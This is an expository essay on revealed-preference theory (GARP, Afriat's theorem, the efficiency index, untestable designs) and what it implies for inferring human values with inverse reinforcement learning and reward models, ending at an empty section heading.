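# Can human values inferred from a few choices be tested, or only fitted?

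## What is inferred from choices, and what it means to fit or to test it

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they choose. A system observes some choices, assumes that a preference lies behind them, and describes that preference. The description may be a ranking of the options, a utility function (a rule that gives each option a number, higher for better) or, in machine learning, a reward function, which scores actions in much the same way. Economists have studied the problem since 1938 under the name of revealed preference. AI developers took it up later, because an agent acting for somebody needs an estimate of what that person would want, and people often find this hard to write down. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may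 get an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

Many different preferences will usually fit a handful of choices, so finding one that fits is easy, and sometimes guaranteed before the person has chosen anything. A fit is evidence about the person only if they could have made choices that no preference of the assumed kind would explain.

### How AI systems infer preferences

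Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function under which the observed actions would have been good choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inverse method assumes people choose over time to maximize expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will bring. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

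Reward models are built from comparisons because an evaluator who could not put a meaningful number on a paragraph can usually say which of two paragraphs is better. Chatbot developers collect many such judgments and fit a neural network to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard method, which converts differences in score into probabilities of preference (the Bradley–Terry model) and then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. The judgments normally come from many evaluators, so the fitted score need not reflect any one evaluator's preferences.

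More recently, researchers have shown a language model a person's past choices. Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and asked it to predict the same subject's choices in 13 new pairs. The model returned only predicted choices, not a utility function. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, ran a similar exercise with simulated customers. When choices are few, the predictions must depend heavily on something besides those choices. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) starts with an agent that has seen no choices and has only its prior, meaning whatever it assumed about the user at the outset. The paper proposes having a language model reason its way to a better prior.

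*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that values are more than preferences, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values that a ranking of options leaves out. A narrower question is whether choices can show that a person has even a preference of the assumed kind. Anyone who fits a reward function faces that question, whatever values turn out to be.

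### An older problem in economics

Utility was an awkward foundation for economics because nobody can observe it. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed describing rational choice purely in terms of observable data. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first, and their later purchases should not reveal the opposite preference. *Is the weak axiom of revealed preference falsifiable*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, quotes a passage in which the economist Andreu Mas-Colell credits Samuelson with the general postulate that a theory's axioms must be "refutable by observable data generated from feasible experiments".

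Samuelson's condition compared purchases directly. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of purchases, in which one bundle is chosen over a second, the second over a third, and so on. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a well-behaved utility function explains a finite list of purchases, which is all any real observer has, exactly when the list contains no cycle of a certain kind (a condition now called GARP). Hal Varian turned this result into practical tests in 1982.

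AI value inference shares this problem with economics, along with much of the mathematics. Rawat and Rust show that a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning is nearly the same model as one that econometricians use to estimate preferences from sequences of decisions. Reward models use a choice formula that economists call the binary logit. In each case, researchers fit an unobservable function to observable choices, assuming that such a function exists.

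However, the two fields expect different things of a model. Rawat writes that an econometrician sees a model as "a set of falsifiable restrictions", while a reinforcement learning researcher sees it as a simulator. A simulator can be very useful even if no one has asked which observations would count against it.

### The terms

A *menu* is the set of options a person can choose from on one occasion. In *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001), each menu was a page listing three to seven bundles of potato chips and fruit juice, and each participant circled one bundle on each of eleven pages. A *data set* is a list of menus and the option the person chose from each.

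A *preference relation* specifies which options are at least as good as which others. It is complete, meaning that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is also transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A *utility function* U represents the relation when U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly if x is at least as good as y. Only the order of the numbers matters for this, so doubling them all gives a function that represents the same relation.

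A *preference model* is the set of preferences or utility functions from which the observer fits one. "All rankings of these options" is a preference model, and "all utility functions that increase with money" is a smaller one. A member of the model *rationalizes* a data set if, on every menu, it ranks the chosen option at least as high as every other option. The data set is *rationalizable* if at least one member of the model rationalizes it.

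The words "at least as high" allow ties, so a utility function that equals 7 everywhere rationalizes every possible data set. A person with that function is indifferent between all options and might choose any of them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, therefore note that utility maximization has no testable implications until the observer adds some restriction, for instance that more of every good is better. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, describe an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, a series of choices between two alternatives. Alice too has to restrict the set of preferences she will consider before she can infer anything from Bob's choices.

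To *fit* a model is to find a member of it that agrees with the choices already seen. To *test* it is to collect choices that could contradict every member, and see whether they do. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, imagine a strategic proponent of a theory who presents experimental evidence for it to a sceptic. The sceptic should ask whether any possible outcome of the experiment would have refuted the theory. If none would have, the proponent has only shown that the theory fits the data, however closely the two agree.

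The *empirical content* of a model is the set of possible observations it rules out, so a model that rules out nothing has no empirical content. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory*, describe it as the set of all falsifiable predictions of a theory. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) follows the economist Reinhard Selten in measuring the share of feasible behaviour that is consistent with the theory. A smaller share means greater empirical content.

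### Three options

Suppose Alice offers Bob three options, A, B and C, two at a time. She assumes he is never indifferent between them, so her preference model consists of the six strict rankings of the three. She starts by asking him to choose between A and B, then between B and C.

| Bob's two answers | Rankings that explain them | What A against C can add |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A, B, C | C over A would contradict every ranking |
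| A over B, C over B | A, C, B or C, A, B | Either answer has an explanation |
| B over A, B over C | B, A, C or B, C, A | Either answer has an explanation |
| B over A, C over B | C, B, A | A over C would contradict every ranking |

Each combination of the two answers fits at least one ranking. Alice could therefore have promised a perfect fit before Bob answered, so the fit is no evidence that he has a ranking at all. His choice between A and C is the first answer that can contradict transitivity. If Bob has chosen A over B and B over C and now chooses C over A, his choices form a cycle, and none of the six rankings fits them.

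Three questions with two answers each have eight possible patterns of answers. The model allows six and rules out the two that form a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), so only those two patterns could refute it in this experiment. If Bob has already chosen A over B and C over B, neither answer to the question about A and C can refute the model. Alice only learns from his answer which of two rankings to keep.

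Real people also make mistakes when they choose. In a second version of their model, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert assume that Bob picks the option he prefers with a probability above one half but below one, so a single circle is evidence against a ranking but does not refute it.

With three options, Alice can check all six rankings by hand. She cannot do this with utility functions over quantities of goods, because there are infinitely many of them. As Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya point out in *General revealed preference theory* (2017), after any finite number of failures, the next function might still fit. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) therefore distinguishes *falsifiable* from *testable*. A theory is falsifiable if some observable pattern of choice is inconsistent with it, and testable if there is also an effective procedure that finds the inconsistency from the data alone. Alice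 can instead look for a contradiction in the choices themselves. She collects everything they reveal (A over B, B over C) and checks whether that relation accounts for the behaviour; if it does not, no other preference will.

### What a claim to have learned a preference contains

A system that claims to have learned what Bob wants is making three claims at once:

- Bob has some stable preference.
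- That preference belongs to the assumed model.
- It is the particular preference that the system has fitted.

They come in order of strength, and evidence for a weaker one may do nothing for a stronger one.

Bob's preferences are stable if one ranking lies behind all his answers. If his tastes change between Monday and Thursday, his choices can form a cycle even though each was sincere and sensible when he made it. Harbaugh and colleagues dealt with this by having participants fill in all eleven pages at one sitting and promising that one page, picked afterwards, would count for real. They caution that someone who passes their test might well fail a more rigorous one.

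Bob may also have a stable ranking that the assumed model does not allow. Expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk, values a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Bob prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so under expected utility theory he should prefer the same prize in both pairs. No utility function for money produces both preferences, but they are consistent as a ranking of the four gambles. People often choose like this, and six of the 13 questions in each half of Ellis and Huang's experiment test for reversals of this kind.

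More data does not repair a wrong model. Rawat simulated a worker who compares career paths by wages and by amenities such as a short commute. With a utility function of the right form, 25 comparisons were enough to find a job-search strategy worth 99.9% as much as the best possible one. A model that treated the amenities of all jobs as equal stayed at 91% even with 5,000 comparisons, though the procedure still produced a fitted utility function.

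The claim to have found a person's particular preference is the hardest to support. Ten options have 3,628,800 strict rankings, while 13 two-way questions have at most 8,192 patterns of answers, so at least one pattern must be consistent with 443 or more rankings. Even unlimited observation of behaviour may not identify the preference. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can reproduce a person's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. But this is generally not the person's true reward, and it can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the utility function of a simulated customer themselves. The customer therefore has a stable preference of a known form, and the only remaining question is whether the language model's recommendations match it.

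A person's choices can pass a consistency test perfectly and still be misleading about what that person wants. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics faculty and graduate students as their standard of adult rationality. These participants knew the theory, and admitted afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the chips and juice they liked. Most had picked bundles at the extreme ends of the menus because they knew this would guarantee consistency. A utility function for chips and juice fits such choices exactly but misdescribes what the economists wanted. The experimenters instead recruited undergraduates at the first meeting of a microeconomics class, before anyone had mentioned revealed preference.

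## The exact test for a utility function, and data that cannot fail it

The economists in the pilot run by Harbaugh and colleagues knew how to pass because the test has an exact form. It applies to purchases from budgets. On each occasion t, an observer records the prices of all the goods, p_t, and the quantities the shopper bought, called the bundle x_t. Any bundle x would have cost p_t·x on that occasion (each quantity times its price, added up), and the shopper's income is taken to be what they spent, p_t·x_t.

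The bundle x_t is *directly revealed preferred* to x if x would have cost no more at the same prices (p_t·x_t ≥ p_t·x), so that the shopper could have bought x but chose x_t. If x would have cost strictly less, x_t is *strictly* directly revealed preferred to x. One bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if a chain of direct comparisons connects them. For example, if x_1 is directly revealed preferred to x_2, and x_2 to x_3, then x_1 is revealed preferred to x_3, even if the shopper could not have afforded x_3 when buying x_1.

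The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) states that if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, by a chain of any length, then x_s is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x_t. This means that no cycle of revealed preferences can contain a strict link. Cycles of only weak links are allowed, because the shopper may be indifferent between all the bundles in them. Afriat called this condition cyclical consistency, and Varian gave it its present name (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*).

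### Two purchases that conflict, and two that do not

Suppose Bob has 10 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2) he buys the bundle (2, 4), meaning two units of the first good and four of the second. Later, at prices (2, 1), he again has 10 to spend and buys (4, 2). The table gives the cost of these two bundles, and of two others he might have bought, at both sets of prices.

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
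|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |
| (4, 3) | 10 | 11 |
| (3, 4) | 11 | 10 |

When Bob bought (2, 4) for 10, he could have had (4, 2) for 8, so (2, 4) is strictly directly revealed preferred to (4, 2). On the second occasion he paid 10 for (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost 8, which reveals the opposite preference. The two purchases form a cycle, so they violate GARP.

Suppose he had bought (4, 3) on the first occasion and (3, 4) on the second. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 11, which was more than he had. Neither purchase reveals which bundle he prefers, so there is no cycle and the data satisfy GARP.

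### Why more has to be better

A constant utility function fits even Bob's conflicting purchases, so the test has to exclude it by assuming that more is better. A weak version of this assumption, called local non-satiation, is enough. It means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. When Bob made his first purchase, the bundle (4, 2) cost only 8, so he could also have afforded every bundle very close to it, including one that was better. What he bought was at least as good as that better bundle, and therefore strictly better than (4, 2). If a lower price didn't let us infer "better" rather than just "at least as good", no set of purchases could contradict utility maximization.

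The argument holds only if the shopper can buy slightly more of something. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example where the shopper can't, because goods come only in whole units. A shopper with 3 to spend buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2), then one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). Each time they choose the more expensive item, which violates GARP. But someone who wants as many items as possible might do this, since 3 buys only one item either way. If the shopper has some use for the leftover money, the violation again counts against utility maximization.

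Harbaugh and colleagues faced a similar problem because their participants chose from short lists of whole bags and boxes. They assumed that participants strictly prefer one bundle to another if it has at least as much of both goods and more of one. Without this stronger assumption, indifference could have explained even choices that looked contradictory.

### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that a shopper who maximizes a utility function of this kind satisfies GARP. A violation would require the utility of some bundle to be greater than itself. Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. For any finite list of purchases, the following statements are equivalent:

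- A preference that satisfies local non-satiation rationalizes the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers U_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each for every purchase, such that U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- A continuous, concave utility function that strictly increases with every good rationalizes the purchases.

The number U_t is the utility of the bundle x_t, and λ_t is roughly the utility of one more unit of money on that occasion. The term p_t·(x_s − x_t) is how much more x_s would have cost than the bundle the shopper bought. If x_s would have cost 2 less, its utility must be at least 2λ_t lower than that of x_t. If it would have cost 3 more, its utility may be up to 3λ_t higher. Requiring λ_t to be positive excludes constant utility. If λ_t could be zero, setting every U_t to 7 and every λ_t to zero would satisfy the inequalities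 for any data.

In the proof that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the absence of cycles guarantees that such numbers exist because it lets the observer sort the purchases into layers. One bundle beats another if it is revealed preferred to the other but not vice versa. The top layer contains the bundles that no other purchased bundle beats, the next layer contains those that only top-layer bundles beat, and so on down. Two bundles in the same layer can get the same utility because neither was strictly cheaper when the shopper bought the other. If one had been, then under GARP the other would beat it, and it would be in a lower layer.

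The observer then assigns numbers from the top layer down. The first layer gets utility 0, and each lower layer gets a utility small enough to satisfy the inequalities from the layers above it. The lower layer's values of λ must then be large enough to allow for the higher utilities. Such values of λ always exist, because every bundle in a higher layer would have cost more than the shopper spent on a bundle in the lower layer.

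These numbers define a utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of U_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) across all purchases t. Any bundle the shopper could afford on occasion t cost no more than x_t, so its utility is at most U_t. The bundle x_t itself has utility exactly U_t, because the inequalities keep the values for all other purchases at least that high. So, according to this function, every purchase was the best the shopper could afford.

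For Bob's conflicting purchases, the inequalities are U_2 ≤ U_1 − 2λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − 2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive. For the purchases (4, 3) and (3, 4), the inequalities are U_2 ≤ U_1 + λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 + λ_2, and setting both Us to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. If a and b are the quantities of the two goods, the resulting utility is min(a + 2b, 2a + b) − 10.

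Other numbers work just as well. With U_1 at 0 and both λs at 1, U_2 can be anything from −1 to 1. One fitted function ranks (3, 4) above (4, 3), another ranks it below, and a third treats them as equal, so the observer still does not know which bundle Bob prefers, even though he has passed the test.

The theorem also shows that if any non-satiated preference fits a finite list of purchases made at fixed prices, a concave utility function fits them too, so such purchases cannot test whether utility is concave. A function is concave if an even mixture of any two bundles is worth at least the average of their utilities. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that people choosing from budgets with fixed prices never reveal the regions where their preferences depart from this shape. Budgets with bent edges, such as those a tax system creates, can reveal them.

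Varian tests the data by listing the direct comparisons, extending them to chains with a standard algorithm, and looking for a chain that a strict comparison contradicts. Another method is to search for the numbers U_t and λ_t by linear programming, which also produces a set of utility values when the data pass.

### The size of a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a single small slip counts as a complete failure. Between 1973 and the early 1990s, several economists analysed the purchases of 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and milk. The experimenters doubled and halved prices over seven weeks. Harbaugh and colleagues report that between 5% and 50% of the patients violated revealed preference, depending on how the analysis handled recording errors. For some patients, an error of one token was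 enough to explain the violation.

Afriat proposed measuring how serious a violation is by shrinking the budgets. For a number e between 0 and 1, x_t counts as directly revealed preferred to x only if x would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent, and the preference is strict if x would have cost less than that. The *efficiency index*, or CCEI (critical cost-efficiency index), is the largest e at which the data satisfy GARP or, if they satisfy it only below some value, that value. Data that satisfy GARP exactly have an index of 1.

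Bob's conflicting bundles each cost 8 when he spent 10. At e = 0.9, his budget in the test is 9. Each bundle still costs strictly less than that, so the violation remains. At e = 0.8, his budget is exactly 8. Both comparisons become weak, so indifference can explain them and GARP holds. His efficiency index is therefore 0.8.

Breaking one link in the cycle removes the violation, so the milder reversal determines the index. Suppose Bob's second purchase had been (3.4, 3.2), which costs 10 at prices (2, 1) and would have cost 9.8 on the first occasion. His other reversal is as large as before, since (2, 4) still cost only 8 when he made the second purchase. But shrinking the budgets by just over 2% removes the first link, so his index is 0.98. Another measure, the money pump, is the total a trader could extract by buying and selling around the cycle. Here that is 0.2 plus 2, or 11% of the 20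 Bob spent.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, found violations in nine of the 38 patients. Eight of the nine had an index of at least 0.91, and the ninth had 0.81, so Bob's 0.8 would have been the lowest in the group. Varian concluded that the patients' behaviour was very close to optimizing, using 0.95 as a cutoff "perhaps for sentimental reasons".

The index is still the standard measure. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets it in terms of money, so that a subject with an index of 0.8 wastes up to 20% of each budget through inconsistent choices. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) objects that nobody has made clear which measure of welfare this waste refers to. It cannot be utility, because no utility function is compatible with the choices. The paper questions the common practice of ranking people by the index and reading the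 differences as degrees of irrationality.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) replies that the shopper may be maximizing utility inefficiently, by paying more than necessary for the utility they get. Suppose Bob's utility is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, the function that fitted his other pair of purchases. Each of the two conflicting bundles then gives him a utility of 8, for which he paid 10 when he could have paid 8. The waste therefore has a definite meaning once the observer has chosen a utility function. But the index does not show that Bob has that function, or that somebody with an index of 0.9 is half as irrational as he is. It is safest to read the index as a measure of how far the budgets must shrink before some utility function fits.

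### Purchases that could not have conflicted

A single purchase cannot violate GARP. A violation would require a strict link from x_1 to itself, so the bundle would have to cost less than itself. One utility function that fits the purchase assigns every bundle its cost at that day's prices. Whichever bundle Bob bought, no bundle he could have bought for the same money or less has higher utility.

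Under a stronger assumption, even one purchase can be informative. Dziewulski and colleagues consider a person who buys claims that pay money in one of two equally likely circumstances. A claim on the first costs 2 and a claim on the second costs 1. The person buys one claim on the first, though the same 2 would have bought two claims on the second, which pay twice as much with the same probability. Any single purchase satisfies GARP, but this one contradicts any utility function that assigns higher utility to a better chance at more money, whichever circumstance it arrives in.

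More purchases do not help if the budgets never cross. Suppose Bob has 10 to spend at prices (1, 2) one year and 12 to spend at prices (1.1, 2.1) the next. No price rises by more than 10%, so anything he buys for 12 in the second year would have cost at least 12/1.1, or about 10.9, in the first, which is more than he had. So whatever Bob buys, his first bundle is not directly revealed preferred to his second.

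The same holds over any number of years as long as income always grows faster than every price. Each year's bundle may be revealed preferred to earlier ones but never to later ones, and a cycle would need both, so none can form. A well-behaved utility function would therefore fit Bob's purchases even if he spent everything on the first good in odd years and everything on the second in even years, or decided by tossing a coin.

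Varian met this problem when he applied his 1982 methods to aggregate consumption in the postwar United States. Incomes had grown a lot while relative prices had changed little, so consumers could typically afford the bundles of earlier years, and the data passed the test. As *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference* explains, budget lines in such data rarely cross, so the data may lack the power to reject the theory. A rejection would also be hard to interpret, because households that are each consistent can produce inconsistent totals when their tastes differ.

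Researchers have found ways to make the budgets cross. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) describes a study of 27 years of aggregate consumption. The study assumed that people divide their spending in the same proportions at every income. Under that assumption, an observer can scale Bob's second-year bundle down to an income of 10 and compare it directly with the first. The data broadly passed, but a failure might have been evidence only against the added assumption. Other economists have used surveys of households with different incomes to estimate how spending changes as income grows, and then tested the choices predicted for budgets that do cross. This is simpler in an experiment, because the experimenter sets the prices. In the hospital study, some relative prices varied by a factor of four.

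When the observer forgives small violations, budgets that cross only slightly can make the test impossible to fail. Suppose Bob has 10 to spend at prices (1, 1), then 10.5 at prices (1, 1.1). His most inconsistent option is to spend everything on the first good, then everything on the second. This violates GARP, but the first bundle would have cost 10 out of 10.5 on the second occasion, and the second about 9.55 out of 10 on the first. His efficiency index is therefore about 0.955, so he cannot fail if the observer accepts any index above 0.95. He could fail the same cutoff on the original budgets, where one relative price was four times the other and the index could have fallen as low as 0.5. A high index is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless the budgets allowed a much lower one.

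Incomplete records can also make failure impossible. Crawford and De Rock cite Varian's 1988 result that if either the prices or the quantities of one good are missing throughout, some values for them will always make the data pass. Suppose Bob, whose purchases of (2, 4) and (4, 2) conflicted, was also buying a third good, which cost 1 per unit and which nobody recorded. If he bought three more units of it on the second occasion, the whole second bundle would have cost 1 more than he spent on the first, instead of 2 less. He could not have afforded it then, so the conflict disappears. The unrecorded good has the same effect as rising income, because it allows every later budget to be larger than the observer thinks.

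Someone who sees only Bob's grocery purchases can still test them by assuming that his ranking of groceries does not depend on what else he buys. This assumption is called weak separability, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that every empirical study of consumption relies on some form of it, explicitly or implicitly. If Bob's grocery purchases then violate GARP, either he has no stable preference or his taste in groceries depends on the rest of his spending.

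### Questions that form no closed loop

Questions about pairs of options involve no prices, but the same reasoning applies. Dziewulski and colleagues count a chosen option as revealed preferred to everything else on the menu, and also to anything that an option on the menu dominates, for example by containing more of every good. The link is strict only if the dominance is strict. Some preference that respects dominance fits the choices if and only if no cycle of links contains a strict one. If the options are films and none dominates another, there are no strict links, so the observer has to rule out ties, as Alice did, before any pattern of answers can fail the test.

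Even with ties ruled out, the answers cannot conflict with a utility function unless the questions form a closed loop. If we draw each option as a dot and each question as a line between two dots, an answer turns the line into an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one. The answers conflict only if the arrows form a cycle, which requires a route along the lines that returns to its starting point without retracing a line. If there is no such route, some utility function fits whatever the person answers.

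A ranking that fits is then easy to construct. Some option has no arrow pointing at it, because otherwise we could follow the arrows backwards forever, which with finitely many options would lead round a cycle. We rank that option first, delete it and its arrows, and repeat with the remaining options.

Several natural ways of asking questions have this defect. Asking about A and B, then C and D, then E and F never uses an option twice. Asking about A and B, then B and C, then C and D repeats some options but never returns to A. Comparing A with each of the other options doesn't form a loop either. If an evaluator judges one pair of chatbot answers per prompt, and no answer appears in more than one pair, the comparisons follow the first pattern, so some strict ranking of the answers reproduces every judgment, however many there are.

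One more question can make it possible for the answers to fail the test. Suppose a person has chosen between A and B, B and C, and C and D. Asking them to choose between D and A closes a loop of four. There are now sixteen possible patterns of answers, two of which are circular and fit no strict ranking. Asking about A and B a second time also makes a loop, the shortest possible, because the person may reverse their first answer.

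The observer's assumptions can also supply comparisons the person never made. Harbaugh and colleagues illustrate this with bundles of two goods. Suppose a person chooses (3, 2) over (2, 4), and then (2, 3) over (4, 2). The two choices have no option in common, but if more is better, (2, 4) beats (2, 3) and (4, 2) beats (3, 2). Together, these rankings form a cycle: (3, 2) over (2, 4) over (2, 3) over (4, 2) over (3, 2). No utility function that increases with both goods fits these choices.

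### When a pass is evidence

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, say it is hard to know whether a pass is a triumph for economic theory or a warning that "almost anything goes". In the designs without crossing budgets or closed loops, a person who tosses a coin is as certain to pass as a person with a stable preference, so a pass cannot favour one explanation over the other.

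A pass is therefore informative only if the person could have failed. The observer can usually check this before collecting any answers, since it depends only on the budgets or questions and the assumptions. With two goods and two budgets, a person can fail only if the budget lines cross. With pairs of options and no ties, the pairs must include a closed loop, or an assumption must complete one. The same check shows whether the test is worth running on existing data.

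Being able to fail is only the minimum requirement for a test. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, hold that a pass is informative only to the extent that the data could rule out economically meaningful departures from the model. Bob's two original budgets meet the minimum. To violate GARP on them, he would have to buy fewer than 3⅓ units of the first good at prices (1, 2) and fewer than 3⅓ units of the second at prices (2, 1). A shopper picking points on the two budget lines at random would do this about one time in nine, so Bob's purchases of (4, 3) and (3, 4) are only very weak evidence that he has a stable preference.

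## Assumptions that let any behaviour count as rational

The observer found a conflict between Bob's purchases of (2, 4) and (4, 2) by assuming that Bob prefers more to less, and that the bundle he bought on the first occasion is the same thing as the identical bundle he passed up on the second. If Bob may instead value a bundle differently depending on the day, or on what else he could have bought, the two purchases involve different things and cannot conflict. They also cannot conflict if the observer allows that Bob may have bought the wrong bundle by mistake and sets no limit on his mistakes.

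Either of these freedoms can make a preference model untestable, even if the observer knows everything Bob would ever do. To make it testable again, the observer has to add a restriction, but cannot tell from the choices alone which restriction is right.

### A utility function for anything that moves

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that every agent maximizes some utility function, using a construction that others had noticed before him. First list what the agent does after every possible history, meaning everything it has observed and done up to that point. Then let U(h, a) equal 1 if the agent takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not. By behaving as it does, the agent collects 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would collect less. (If a different action could prolong the process and so earn more later, the function can pay nothing after the first departure.)

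*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. Its twitching counts as maximising a utility function if we assume that the creature wants to make exactly the twitch it does make in each exact situation, whatever happens afterwards.

The same construction works for Bob's circle of choices (A over B, B over C and C over A). It assigns a utility of 1 to "A when the alternative is B", "B when the alternative is C" and "C when the alternative is A", and 0 to the three options he rejected, so each choice has a higher utility than its alternative. Alice now has six options instead of three, and each appears in only one question, so the questions no longer form a closed loop. All eight patterns of answers are therefore rationalizable, including the two that used to refute the model.

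Shah was answering some writers' argument that a very capable AI must act like a utility maximizer, because otherwise somebody could exploit it through a circular series of trades, and that utility maximizers are dangerous. A traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley and back to San Francisco, seems to have lost $150 in this way, but may have wanted a round trip. As Grace remarks, nobody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home feels cheated by the airline. If all behaviour maximizes some utility function and only some behaviour is dangerous, then we cannot infer that an agent is dangerous, or what it wants, just from knowing that it is a utility maximizer.

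### Deciding what counts as the same outcome

Finding out what the agent would have done in other circumstances would not rule out Shah's construction, which already starts from a list of what the agent would do after every history, including histories that never happen. Counterfactual choices can conflict only if the observer treats an option in one situation as the same as an option in another.

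An agent could have inconsistent preferences between whole histories, preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. But only one complete history ever happens, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in a discussion that broadly supports Shah. Nobody can watch an agent choose X over Y and then restart the world to offer it Y or Z. An observer could ask the agent about such choices, but would then be relying on its answers rather than its behaviour.

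A stronger reply is to restrict utility to outcomes, such as where the traveller is and how much money they have. The traveller ends up in the same place with $150 less, which contradicts any utility function that increases with money. With this restriction, some behaviour no longer counts as rational, but some reasonable goals are excluded too. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world may not show whether the author has succeeded. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

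If an outcome is a complete snapshot of the world, the restriction is also too weak. The traveller comes back older and with memories of the journey, so they never return to the same state. The circular trip is evidence against the model only if the observer decides that these differences do not matter.

Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows which sets of policies such a reward can make optimal, where a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, in each state. The set must contain all the policies that choose only from a list of acceptable actions for each state, and no others. A reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal.

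No such reward can express the task "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, then so is going left in some states and right in others. This limits the instructions a designer can give through a reward, but it hardly limits what an observer might see. Any rule that picks one action for each state is optimal under some such reward. For example, a person who always goes left is acting optimally under a reward for going left. Behaviour can contradict the restriction only if the person acts differently in the same state, and even then the observer has to rule out indifference between the actions.

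### When two apples are different options

An observer who ignored every difference between occasions would also go wrong, because some differences matter to people. In a well-known 1993 example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. No strict ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" explains both choices, but the guest is consistent if "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves one for somebody else" are different options. Sen also described a person who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would leave if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host. He concluded that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without considering what the person is trying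 to do.

The philosopher John Broome discussed the case of Maurice, whose preferences form a circle. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go climbing than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. Maurice can defend his preferences by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. From best to worst, he then ranks staying at home when the alternative was Rome, visiting Rome, climbing, and staying at home when the alternative was climbing.

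If Maurice may divide options whenever he likes, anything he does is consistent with transitivity. We cannot even learn from his choices whether he prefers one way of staying at home to the other, because he could never be offered both at once. Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice might be such a difference, but getting the offer on a Tuesday presumably is not.

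With this rule, transitivity again rules out some patterns of choice, but the rule assumes a view of what is reasonable to care about. Two observers who disagree about cowardice could disagree about whether Maurice's three choices are consistent. The problem is small in an experiment with chips and juice, since few people would care which page a bag of chips appeared on. It is larger when the choices involve manners, courage or loyalty, as they often do when people talk about values.

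### Evidence from inside the agent

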